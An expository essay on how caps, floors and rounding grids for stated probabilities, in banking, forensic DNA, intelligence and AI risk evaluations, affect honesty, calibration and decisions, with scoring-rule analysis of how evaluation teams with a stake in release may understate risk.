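# Caps, floors and rounding rules on stated probabilities: what they do to honesty and calibration in risk reporting

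## What a limit on stated probabilities is, and what it could distort

A reporting limit is a rule that restricts which probabilities an expert may state when advising on risk. It may set a lowest or highest permitted figure, or give the expert a short list of numbers or phrases to choose from. Intelligence agencies, banking supervisors, forensic laboratories and forecasting websites all have such rules. An institution may adopt one to restrain overconfident experts or to keep its language uniform. However, the limit can make the probability a reader sees differ from the one the expert believes.

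Developers of AI models face the same choice. Before release, they test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They then have to tell managers, governments or the public how much risk remains, often with a label such as "low". Suppose an evaluation team has tested a new model and believes there is a 0.1% chance that releasing it leads to a predefined kind of catastrophe within a year, but the institution allows no figure below 1%. If the team writes "1%", it reports ten times its own estimate of the risk.

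A limit can also bias a decision towards release. If a team believes the chance is 10% but its institution lets it state at most 5%, writing "5%" understates the team's estimate of the risk by half.

### Floors, caps and grids

A floor is the lowest probability an expert may state. For example, some banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need, and they must estimate the chance that each borrower defaults within a year. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, an international standard for these banks whose current text takes effect in November 2028, requires them to use a figure of at least 0.05% in the capital formula, except for loans to sovereign states. A bank that estimates a borrower's chance of default at 0.02% must calculate its capital as if it were 0.05%.

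A cap is the highest value an expert may state, and a floor is the lowest. Forensic DNA laboratories have a cap on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA result is if the suspect left the stain than if an unrelated stranger did. The British Forensic Science Regulator's *The use of allele frequency databases to assign a likelihood ratio* (2026) recommends a cap of one billion. In the simplest case, a complete profile from one person that fully matches the suspect, the ratio equals one divided by the probability that a random stranger would match. A cap of one billion on the ratio is therefore a floor of one in a billion on the match probability. For any yes-or-no event, a floor on the probability of one outcome is likewise a cap on the probability of the other. An expert who may not go below 1% for "catastrophe" may not go above 99% for "no catastrophe". The forecasting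 website Metaculus applies both limits openly and accepts only predictions between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

A grid is a short list of permitted values or words to which the expert rounds every estimate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, imposes one in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood must pick from seven bands, each with two approved wordings. The lowest band, "almost no chance" or "remote", covers 1 to 5%, and the highest, "almost certain" or "nearly certain", covers 95 to 99%. An analyst who thinks an event is 10% likely has to write "very unlikely" or "highly improbable", the terms for 5 to 20%. This grid also has a floor of 1% and a cap of 99%.

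How an expert reports an estimate that lies beyond the limit matters as much as where the limit is. A clamped report gives the limit as if it were the estimate, for example "1%" for a belief of 0.1%. The Basel floor produces clamped figures. A censored report gives only the side of the limit on which the estimate lies, such as "below 1%" for a lower limit or "5% or more" for an upper one. British forensic practice has moved from clamped to censored reports. Laboratories used to describe very large likelihood ratios as "in the order of one billion". The Forensic Science Regulator now prefers "in excess of one billion" or "at least one billion", because the calculated ratio may exceed a billion by many orders of magnitude. A full match at 15 of the DNA sites that British laboratories test gives a ratio of at least about a trillion, so the old wording understated the evidence by a factor of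 at least about a thousand.

A censored report can still be false if the expert merely assumes that the estimate lies beyond the limit. With an older British test that covers ten sites, the most common profile in the East and Southeast Asian population yields a ratio of only 550 to 663 million. The regulator therefore tells laboratories to calculate the ratio for every such match instead of assuming it exceeds a billion.

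Reporting limits are easy to confuse with risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which an institution must act, for instance by delaying a release. It restricts what the institution does, not what number it reports. Under a threshold of 1%, a team that believes the risk is 0.1% writes "0.1%" and can go ahead with the release, while a team that believes it is 3% writes "3%" and waits. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a body of mostly North American forensic practitioners, lets laboratories cap likelihood ratios at one trillion or higher. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025) warn laboratories to make sure that nobody mistakes the cap for a point at which identity is certain. A juror who hears the same figure of one trillion in several cases could easily assume that it is the threshold for proving a match.

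### Calibration, resolution and scores

Two properties make a set of probability statements good. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the frequency with which the events happen. Suppose the team assesses 1,000 models, believes 0.1% each time, and is right to. About one release in the thousand ends in catastrophe. Reports of "0.1%" would match that frequency. Reports of "1%" imply ten catastrophes, so they are out by a factor of ten even though the team's judgement is perfect. (Nobody will ever observe a thousand comparable releases, which is a large part of the difficulty with AI. Weather forecasters do have that many days.)

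Resolution is how far the stated probabilities separate the cases that happen from those that do not. Suppose we add another 1,000 models, each with a real chance of 1%. About ten more catastrophes follow, which makes the overall frequency 11 in 2,000, or 0.55%. A team free to state its beliefs sorts the models into two groups, with frequencies of 0.1% and 1%. The standard measure of resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, which here is 0.0045 squared, or about 0.00002. Under a floor of 1%, all 2,000 models receive the same figure and form a single group, so the resolution is zero. Calibration does not guarantee resolution. A team that wrote "0.55%" for every model would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its figures would not show which half was riskier.

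Institutions use scoring rules to judge single forecasts and reward forecasters. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Some intuitive rules reward dishonesty. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster states the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, and their score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. The honest answer, 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while 5% scores 0.80. Under the same rule, the team that believes the probability is 0.1% would get its best average score by writing "0%".

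A proper scoring rule removes this temptation, because stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) define the strict version in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. For a forecaster with belief p, a rule with score s is strictly proper if the expected value of s, calculated with p, is higher for the report p than for any other report q. This assumes that the forecaster is allowed to report p. A reporting limit can prevent this, which lowers the expected score and sometimes leads to a worse decision.

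The two best-known proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. After a report of "1%" it is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, if nothing happens, and 0.99 squared, or 0.9801, if the catastrophe comes. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. For the four figures in the two cases the scores are:

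| Stated chance of catastrophe | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.6 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | −0.051 | −3.0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | −0.105 | −2.3 |

The Brier score is nearly the same for forecasts of 0.1% and 1%, whether or not the event occurs. The logarithmic score differs substantially between them, but only if the event occurs. A forecaster who lowers a forecast from 1% to 0.1% gains 0.009 if the event does not occur and loses 2.3 if it does. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity if the event occurred. The limits on Metaculus prevent that. On the site's main scale, a rescaled logarithmic score on which a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100, the worst possible score is −897.

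### Three questions about honesty

People who call a reporting limit dishonest may mean that the reporter asserts something they do not believe. They may instead mean that the reader may come away with a false belief, whether or not the reporter was sincere. Or they may mean that the limit removes information, which can happen even when nobody has said anything false and nobody is deceived.

In *Lying and Certainty*, the philosopher of language Marsili counts an assertion as insincere if the speaker's degree of belief differs significantly from the degree the sentence expresses. What counts as significant is open, and for small probabilities it depends heavily on how the gap is measured. The difference between 0.1% and 1% is less than one percentage point, far smaller than the 25 points in Marsili's own example, but the ratio is tenfold, compared with twofold in the mirror case. The ratio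 is probably the better measure for risk reports, since expected deaths are proportional to the probability.

The direction of the distortion also matters. Marsili imagines a politician who thinks it 75% likely that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. "Certainly Iraq has them" and "perhaps Iraq has them" are equally far from his belief, yet people find "certainly" more insincere because it commits him to more than he can support, while "perhaps" sounds prudent. This does not automatically carry over to numbers, since overstating the chance of a catastrophe also understates the chance of safety. In a release decision, though, the claim that needs support is that the model is safe. The floor makes the team sound less sure of that than it is, while the cap makes the other team sound surer, so by Marsili's reasoning the cap produces the more insincere statement.

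Reporters can deceive even when they say only what they believe. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) retells the case of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with Valentino the night before. Her answer is not a lie under the traditional definition, because she believes it, but she is trying to mislead her boyfriend.

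The censored report does well by these standards. The team that believes 0.1% also believes that the chance is below 1%, so "below 1%" is sincere. A reader who takes the phrase literally forms a true belief and loses only information about the size of the risk, since the same words would cover 0.9% and one in a million. This assessment assumes that the team doesn't intend the phrase to mislead. A team that believed 0.9% and wrote "below 1%" in the hope that readers would imagine something far smaller would be doing what Mary did.

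Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard for forecasters who report a range of probabilities instead of a single one. They count the report as truthful only if the range matches the forecaster's own uncertainty. By this standard, "below 1%" is truthful from a team that can't be more precise, but not from a team that believes the probability is 0.1%, because that team's belief is more precise than its report. The standard is sensible for a system meant to draw out everything an expert knows, but it seems too strong as an account of honesty, because it would count anyone who answers a question truthfully but incompletely as dishonest. On the traditional view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaving something unsaid is not lying, although a minority of writers count it as lying when the speaker withholds in order to deceive.

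A team that reports an unexplained "1%" may be asserting a probability it does not believe. If so, the reader will wrongly conclude that the team believes the risk is 1%, and will be unable to tell this model from one that really does carry a 1% risk. Whether the team has lied is less clear, because the traditional definition of lying requires an intention to deceive and the team may only be following a rule, but the reader is misinformed either way.

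### What a publicly known convention changes

If everyone knows the rule, the same "1%" can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". He means that it is an inconvenient time to call and expects the visitor to understand that, so he deceives nobody. Ordinary rounding relies on a similar tolerance. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, a paper in the philosophy of language, discusses a speaker who gives a distance of 796 miles as "800 miles", and endorses earlier evidence that such a statement is strictly false, even if it is acceptable in conversation. Rounding 12% to "10%" requires no more tolerance than this, but turning 0.1% into "1%" requires much more and needs an explicit rule.

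If a rule tells readers how to interpret the clamped figure, for instance a line in every report explaining that "1%" means "1% or less", the figure means the same as a censored one. The report is then sincere and doesn't mislead the reader, and the only loss is information. But this works only for readers who know the rule. Officials who work with the institution every week may know it, while a journalist who quotes the bare figure may not. For a similar problem, SWGDAM asks laboratories to state the rule in the report. A laboratory may report that it has excluded a person without giving the likelihood ratio, provided that the report specifies the value below which the laboratory makes exclusions.

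The convention also needs a band that includes the probability being reported. The American intelligence grid is public, and ODNI wants customers to receive the message the analyst intended. If the evaluation team had to use that grid, its nearest terms would be "almost no chance" and "remote". A reader who looked them up would find 1 to 5%, which is ten to fifty times what the team believes, and would be misled by knowing the definition. Labelling the lowest band "5% or less" would fix this.

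No convention lets the reader recover the original number, but the institution can keep it. The SWGDAM guidelines require a laboratory that caps its likelihood ratios to retain the calculated values in the case record. An evaluation team could likewise record its 0.1%, and anyone with access to the file could later check the team's actual beliefs against events.

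## What scoring rule theory predicts when some answers are forbidden

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters are free to state what they believe. Suppose an institution pays its evaluation team by such a rule but accepts no figure below 1%. If the team believes the probability is 0.1%, it cannot report the figure with the highest expected payment and must choose another. Assume for now that the team cares only about its score, not about whether the release goes ahead.

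### The nearest permitted answer

Under the Brier score, a little algebra settles the choice. Call the team's belief p and its report q. The team expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p and of q² otherwise, which averages out at

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The team cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. It controls only (p − q)², the squared distance between its belief and its report, so its best report is the allowed value closest to its belief. That is "1%" for a belief of 0.1% under a 1% floor, and "5%" for a belief of 10% under a 5% cap.

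Every other strictly proper score leads to the same answer. To see why, imagine a reader who can pay t units for a safeguard that would prevent a harm of one unit. Buying it makes sense if the chance of harm is above t. A reader who relies on the report q instead of the team's belief p makes a different choice only if t lies between q and p. The team then expects that reader to lose the difference between t and p, either by paying t to avert an expected harm of only p, or by accepting an expected harm of p to save only t. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) generalises an old result about such readers. Leaving aside technical exceptions, any proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of their losses over all values of t from 0 to 1, and scores differ only in the weights.

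If a team believes 0.1%, a report of "1%" misleads readers whose t lies between 0.1% and 1%. A report of "3%" misleads those readers and also readers whose t lies between 1% and 3%. Moving a report further from the belief can only add losses. Fissler and Ziegel (2017) discuss this property in general in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*: a forecast between the true value and another forecast should have at least as good an expected score as the other one. For a single number, strict properness guarantees this under weak conditions. Under any strictly proper score, a team therefore states the floor when its belief is below the floor and the cap when its belief is above the cap.

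An honest team that follows its incentives will clamp its report, so a clamped report need not mean the team is dishonest or calculating. The effect on effort is more worrying, because the team gets its best expected score by answering "1%" whether it believes the probability is 0.9% or one in a million. The score therefore gives it no reason to find out which is right.

Once a forecast covers three or more outcomes, the best permitted report can depend on which proper score is used. Suppose the team gives 89.9% to no incident, 10% to a minor incident and 0.1% to a catastrophe, and a floor forces the last figure up to 1%. The extra 0.9 points must come from the other two figures. Under the Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, the team does best to take 0.45 points from each and report 89.45% and 9.55%. Under the logarithmic score, it does best to shrink both in proportion, to about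 89.1% and 9.9%. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) studies the same problem in statistical modelling. All proper scores favour the true value when it is available, but they can favour different substitutes when it is not. A floor for catastrophes therefore also changes the figures for minor incidents, by an amount that depends on the score.

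### Borders on a grid

On a grid, the team chooses between neighbouring values. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, treat a short list of answers as an ordinary score with most of the possible reports removed. Each belief goes to the permitted value with the smallest expected loss, so each value collects an unbroken interval of beliefs. The score determines where one interval ends and the next begins. Under the Brier score, the border between two permitted values a and b is halfway between them. Under the logarithmic score, with a the smaller value, it lies at

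p = ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] / (ln[b/a] + ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]).

For small probabilities this is below the halfway point, because the logarithmic score punishes an understated risk more heavily than an overstated one.

| Neighbouring permitted values | Border under the Brier score | Border under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | 0.39% |
| 1% and 5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 4.0% |

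A team that believes the probability of an event is 0.5% and must choose between "0.1%" and "1%" should write "0.1%" under the Brier score and "1%" under the logarithmic score. Two honest teams with the same belief could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of ten only because their employers use different scoring rules.

An institution that uses a grid of words or bands also has to decide what each answer pays. Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out when payments can make the truthful answer to a multiple-choice question the best one. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia explain in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* that, for the probability of a yes-or-no event, such payments exist if and only if each answer covers a single interval. An answer pays one amount if the event happens and another if it does not, so its expected payment is a straight line when plotted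 against p. The team picks the answer whose line is highest at its own belief. A line that is highest at two points is also highest everywhere between them. So no payments can make truthful answers best when one answer is "extreme", meaning below 1% or above 99%, and another covers everything in the middle.

Censored reports pass this test. Suppose the answer "below 1%" pays $1 if no catastrophe happens, and "1% or more" pays $99 if one does. If a team believes the probability of catastrophe is p, its expected payments are 1 − p and 99p dollars, which are equal when p is exactly 1%. A team that believes 0.1% expects about $1.00 from "below 1%" and about 10 cents from "1% or more".

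But an institution can easily get the payments wrong. In the American intelligence grid, "almost no chance" covers 1 to 5% and "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20%. Suppose an agency scored its analysts by treating each phrase as the middle of its band, 3% and 12.5%, and applying the Brier score. The border between the phrases would then be 7.75%, so an analyst who believed 6% would score best with "almost no chance", although the published standard requires "very unlikely". With the logarithmic score, the border would be 6.7%, still above 5%. Frongillo and Kash's characterisation allows for a fixed bonus on each answer, which can move the border back to 5%. "Very unlikely" would need a bonus of about 0.005 on the Brier scale, and the higher bands would need bonuses of their own.

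### What a limit costs in score

The cost of a forbidden answer has a general formula. Let G(p) be the expected score of a team that honestly reports its belief p, with higher scores being better. For a proper score, G is a convex curve. Frongillo and Kash give the expected loss from reporting q instead as

G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q),

where G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. This is the vertical gap, at the point p, between the curve and its tangent at q. For the Brier score the gap is (p − q)², as before. For the logarithmic score it is

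p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the report to the belief. Its unit is the nat, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The table applies both formulas to the two teams from the introduction. It gives the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so that all four columns show penalties.

| Belief and report | Brier penalty if honest | Added by the limit | Logarithmic penalty if honest | Added by the limit |
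|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, stated as "1%" | 0.000999 | 0.000081 | 0.0079 | 0.0067 |
| 10%, stated as "5%" | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.325 | 0.021 |

The cap adds more to the expected penalty than the floor does: 31 times as much under the Brier score and three times as much under the logarithmic score. But the floor causes the larger percentage increase over the logarithmic penalty that an honest team must expect anyway, raising it by 85%, compared with 6% for the cap.

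Still, a 1% floor can never hurt a team's score much. Even a team that is certain no catastrophe can happen loses only about 0.010 nats by writing "1%". But a team that writes "one in a million" when the right figure is 1% loses 0.082 nats, about eight times as much, and that loss grows without limit as the stated figure approaches zero.

That asymmetry is the best theoretical case for a floor, because the calculations in the table assume that the team's belief is correct. If it is wrong, the expected loss depends on the distance between the report and the true risk. A floor that raises "0.1%" to "1%" then improves the expected score whenever the true risk is closer to 1%, with distance measured by the scoring rule. Using the borders computed for the grid, the floor helps if the true risk is above 0.39% under the logarithmic score, or above 0.55% under the Brier score. The team would therefore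 have to underestimate the risk about fourfold under the logarithmic score, or more than fivefold under the Brier score, before the floor helped. Whether experts make errors that large is an empirical question.

### Relabelling repairs calibration but not resolution

Suppose the team's beliefs are correct and those under 1% average 0.2%. If the team reports "1%" for all of them, the events it labels "1%" happen 0.2% of the time. Anyone with a long enough record could replace "1%" with "0.2%", and the reports would then be perfectly calibrated.

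Their resolution would still be zero, because every model has the same label. Suppose that out of a thousand such models, 800 have a risk of 0.05% each and 200 have a risk of 0.8% each, which gives the average of 0.2%. The 200 riskier models account for 1.6 of the two expected catastrophes.

Under the Brier score, the team's expected penalty per model is 0.001987 if it states its beliefs freely. The floor raises that to 0.002060, an increase of 73 millionths. Relabelling lowers the penalty to 0.001996, which leaves 9 millionths of the increase, or about an eighth. Under the logarithmic score, the floor adds 0.0065 nats to the expected penalty per model, and about a quarter of that remains after relabelling.

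Meteorologists run into the same loss when they sort forecasts into bins. The traditional breakdown of the Brier score has three terms: reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and the frequency of the event there, so it is zero under perfect calibration. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, point out that these terms no longer add up to the Brier score if forecasts within a bin differ. The full equation is

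Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance.

The within-bin variance measures how much the forecasts in the same bin differ. The within-bin covariance, which the equation doubles, measures whether the higher forecasts in a bin go with more events. If a forecaster replaces every forecast with its bin's average, both terms disappear, so the forecaster loses skill equal to the doubled covariance minus the variance. In the example of the thousand models, with everything under 1% in one bin, the expected doubled covariance is 18 millionths and the variance is 9 millionths, which leaves the 9 millionths that relabelling could not recover. A floor of 1% loses more skill because its label is not the bin's average.

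The equation also shows when coarse reporting does no harm. If the small differences between forecasts are noise, the covariance is zero and replacing the forecasts with their average improves the score. Merging the forecasts in a bin makes the score worse only if a difference of one percentage point between them goes with a difference of more than half a point in how often the event happens. A floor of 1% therefore discards useful information only if the team can tell a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.8% at least that well.

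The lost information can be substantial when forecasts are skilful and cover the whole range of probabilities. Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19. With very few bins, the three traditional terms added up to as much as 25% more, which is the score a user would get from the bin averages alone. Such binning is common, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was then issuing seasonal temperature forecasts in seven categories, the lowest covering 0 to 10%. Studies of re-scored forecasts address separately how much real forecasters lose by rounding.

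### Small score losses can hide large decision losses

A Brier score does not measure money or lives, so a loss of 73 millionths is not necessarily negligible. Suppose a decision-maker can buy a $1 million safeguard for each of the thousand models, and each safeguard fully prevents a $500 million harm. Buying one pays if the model's risk is above one in 500, or 0.2%. A decision-maker who sees the team's real beliefs buys safeguards for the 200 riskier models, at a cost of $200 million. The other 800 models are expected to cause 0.4 catastrophes, or $200 million of harm, bringing the total to $400 million.

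Under the 1% floor, every model's stated risk is five times the break-even level for a safeguard. A decision-maker who believes the figure protects every model and spends $1 billion. Relabelling the reports "0.2%" makes them perfectly calibrated but saves nothing. The stated risk then equals the break-even level, so protecting every model or none has the same expected cost of $1 billion. Saving money would require reports that distinguish the two groups of models.

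The Brier score barely reflects this loss because it gives equal weight to readers with every value of t, the ratio of the safeguard's cost to the harm. In this example the floor misleads only readers whose t lies between 0.05% and 1%, which is less than 1% of the range. The logarithmic score weights readers in proportion to 1/[t(1 − t)], so a reader with t = 0.2% counts about 125 times as much as one with t = 50%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for rare catastrophes, though no single set of weights will match every institution's decisions.

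The single-model cases show that a score can be a poor measure of the stakes. If the team believes 0.1% but the floor makes it report "1%", a reader buys the $1 million safeguard against an expected harm of only $0.5 million. If the team believes 10% but the cap makes it report "5%", and the possible harm is $15 million, the report implies an expected harm of $0.75 million. The reader therefore declines the same safeguard and accepts an expected harm of $1.5 million. Each reader is worse off by $0.5 million, although the Brier loss from the cap is 31 times the loss from the floor.

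Ehm and colleagues propose showing such differences by plotting average loss against t, in what they call a Murphy diagram. For the thousand models, the curves for the free and floored reports would coincide above 1% and separate between 0.05% and 1%. An institution could check whether any of its decision thresholds lie in that range. If they are all above 1%, the floor does not increase its loss on these models.

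Forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths, pose a harder problem. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast that gets the extreme outcomes wrong. It also shows that a forecast can be well calibrated overall but not for extreme outcomes.

### How limits compound

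Risk assessments often combine many probabilities into a total, and a limit on each probability can distort the total far more than a limit on the total itself. Suppose a team identifies twenty independent pathways to a catastrophe and gives each a probability of 0.05%. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9995²⁰, or about 1%. If a floor forces the team to enter 1% for each pathway, the total becomes 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Each entry is off by less than one percentage point, with a Brier loss of only 0.00009, but the loss on the total is 0.03, more than 300 times as large.

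The problem arises whether or not the pathways are independent. The true total cannot exceed the sum of the parts, which is 1%. With floored entries, the calculated total could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how the team assumes the pathways are connected. Applying the floor only to the final figure avoids nearly all the distortion. The team would calculate 0.995% from its unrestricted estimates and publish "1%".

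Ordinary rounding does less harm to a sum than a floor does, because some rounding errors can cancel, while a floor can only push estimates up. Kahng and colleagues consider an admissions committee that wants to know how many applicants will accept its offers, and asks each applicant which of several intervals contains their probability of accepting. With n applicants and k equal intervals, an estimate based on the midpoints can be wrong by as much as n/(2k), which is one student for twenty applicants and ten intervals. If the committee instead shifts each applicant's intervals by a random amount, some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The typical error then grows in proportion to √n/k, and in this example is at most about a quarter of a student.

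When several things must all happen, their estimated probabilities multiply. A catastrophe that requires three independent safeguards to fail, each with probability 0.1%, has a probability of one in a billion. A floor of 1% on each failure raises the calculated figure to one in a million. Caps lower the combined estimate and can hide a serious danger. If an attack requires ten steps and each has a 99% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole attack has a 90% chance of success. A cap of 90% on each step lowers the calculated figure to 35%.

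### Scoring ranges instead of points

A team that cannot settle on a single number may prefer to report a range, such as "0.05% to 0.8%", which conveys more than "below 1%" and avoids false precision. But truthful ranges are hard to reward. Singh and colleagues call a score proper for ranges if, for every probability inside the forecaster's range, the truthful range has at least as good an expected score as any other report. They prove that any score of the usual kind that meets this condition must be the same for every report, so it gives no incentive to be truthful.

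Suppose one team believes the probability is exactly 0.1%, and another has no idea, so its honest range is 0 to 100%. To keep the precise team honest, "0.1%" must have at least as high an expected score as "0 to 100%" when the true probability is 0.1%. To keep the ignorant team honest, "0 to 100%" must have at least as high an expected score as "0.1%" at every true probability, including 0.1%. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score when the true probability is 0.1%, and the same argument applies to any other number. So the expected score of an honest point forecast always equals that of "0 to 100%", which is a straight line in the true probability p. A score penalizes a false point forecast only through the gap between the curve of honest expected scores and its tangent. When that curve is a straight line, there is no gap, so false point forecasts are not penalized.

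This is consistent with the payments that elicited "below 1%", which work for a team that believes a single probability and chooses between non-overlapping intervals. If the team instead believed a range from 0.5% to 2%, "below 1%" would be a better answer at the low end of that range and a worse one at the high end, so the team could not say which answer was best.

Singh and colleagues' solution is for the decision-maker to say in advance how they will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging or by assuming the worst. The decision-maker then pays the forecaster a share of whatever the decision yields. An honest range is then never worse for the forecaster than another report, but it may be no better. A decision-maker who assumes the worst would treat "0.05% to 0.8%" like "0.8%" when deciding on a safeguard, so the team would earn the same from either.

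Choosing the averaging rule at random removes the tie. Singh and colleagues prove that the truthful range can be strictly the best report if the decision-maker announces only the odds of choosing each rule in a family, then picks one after seeing the report. The decision-maker could, for example, draw a random point between the two ends of the stated range and apply the Brier score to it. If the team misstates either end, the drawn point will almost always differ from the point the same draw would pick from its real range, and the team expects to lose the square of the difference.

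The proof requires the decision-maker to have a single best action at every probability. A choice between releasing and not releasing a model doesn't meet this requirement, because both actions are equally good at the threshold, so an institution would need a graded response or an artificial score like the one just described. The proof also assumes that the team resolves its own uncertainty by whichever rule the decision-maker draws, which a cautious team might refuse to do. At very low probabilities, the incentive to report honestly is weak. With an even draw, overstating the upper end as 1% instead of 0.8% worsens the team's Brier score by an average of about 1.3 millionths.

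A floor would defeat the purpose of such a scheme. If neither end of a range may be below 1%, a team whose honest answer is "0.05% to 0.8%" scores best by reporting "1% to 1%", which looks more precise than the range it believes.

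## What happens when the reporter cares about the decision

The people who estimate a model's risk often work for the company that wants to release it, and they may hold shares in the company or expect a bonus from the launch. If only the score mattered to them, they would report the permitted figure closest to their belief. But they may report a different figure, and accept a worse score, to get the decision they want.

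Suppose the company releases a model if the team's stated risk is at or below a threshold T. The team pays a penalty of K times its Brier score, and a release is worth B to it. Assume for now that everybody eventually learns whether a release would have led to a catastrophe, even when the company holds the model back. A team whose belief p is above T has two options worth considering. It can report p and lose B, or it can report exactly T, the closest figure that still allows the release. Reporting T adds K(p − T)² to its expected penalty. Understating the risk therefore pays if K(p − T)² is less than B, which means that

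p < T + √(B/K).

Take T = 1%, K = 1 and B = 0.0004. The square root is 0.02, or two percentage points, so the team reports every belief between 1% and 3% as "1%". A team that believes 0.5% reports it honestly because it gets its release anyway. At 4% the team is also honest, because the penalty for lying would outweigh the benefit of release. A large collection of such reports would have many figures at 1% and none between 1% and 3%. Outsiders can look for this bunching in banks' records.

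Because of the square root, even a tiny stake distorts reports substantially. If the score can cost the team at most $10,000, a $4 gain from the release is enough to make the team understate the probability by two points. A $1,000 gain would lead it to report anything up to about 33% as "1%". If the release were worth $1 million to the team, the company would have to set K at $2.5 billion to keep the understatement within two points.

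The logarithmic score offsets the team's stake in the decision better than the Brier score does when probabilities are low. With the same K and B, the team would understate its belief as "1%" only if that belief were no higher than about 1.3%, because a small misstatement near that figure reduces the expected score by about fifty times as much as under the Brier score.

A company that knew B and K could also lower its official threshold to allow for the understatement. If teams understate by up to half a point, a threshold of 0.5% releases exactly the models they believe are at or below 1%. If they understate by up to two points, no threshold is low enough, because they can report zero for a model they believe is at 2%.

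### Adding a limit

A floor above the decision threshold, or a cap below it, settles the decision in advance. If the threshold is 1% and the floor is 2%, every report blocks the release. If the cap is 0.5%, every report allows the release, even one from a team that believes the risk is 10%. In both cases the team has no reason to shade its figures, because no figure it could report would change the outcome. Its reports are then honest except where the limit alters them, but they are useless for the decision.

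A floor exactly at the threshold is less obviously harmful, because the company releases the same models as it would without the floor. But teams that believe the risk is 0.01% now write "1%", as do teams that believe it is 2.9% and understate it. An auditor can therefore no longer treat a cluster of reports at 1% as a sign of understatement.

A cap slightly above the threshold makes understatement worse. Suppose the cap is 2%. A team that believes 3.2% cannot report that figure, so its choice is between "2%" and "1%", both of which are wrong. The extra penalty for choosing "1%" is smaller than it would be if the honest figure were available. For a cap c between T and T + √(B/K), the team understates every belief up to

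(T + c)/2 + B/[2K(c − T)].

In the running example, this limit is 3% without a cap. It rises to 3.5% with a cap of 2%, 5.25% with a cap of 1.5%, and 21% with a cap of 1.1%.

### Cancelling the stake

A company could instead try to remove the team's interest in the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2012) proves that truthful reporting is best for the expert if and only if the payment equals an ordinary proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision. In the example, the company would deduct B from the team's pay each time it released a model. It would need to promise the deduction beforehand, but would not need to reveal its threshold.

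But the company has to know the stake, B. If it knows B only to within a margin δ and estimates it in a consistent way, the square of the misstatement can be as large as δ/m, where m measures how sharply the score penalizes a misstatement. For the Brier score, m is K. The formula for bunching is the special case in which the company assumes a stake of zero. If the company puts the stake at 0.0003 when it is really 0.0004, the remaining 0.0001 is still enough for the team to report beliefs of up to 2% as "1%", so deducting three quarters of the stake only halves the range of misreported beliefs. If the company overestimates the stake by 0.0001, the team prefers a delay and reports beliefs below 1% as slightly more than 1%.

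Boutilier recommends making the score steep near the decision threshold, since misreports elsewhere don't change the decision. He also says that compensation is practical mainly when the expert's interests roughly match the decision-maker's, when the stake is small, or when the expert has no choice about reporting. An employee's bonus might be a small enough stake. A regulator could hardly compensate a company for the whole value of a major release, and a company that assesses its own product would be compensating itself.

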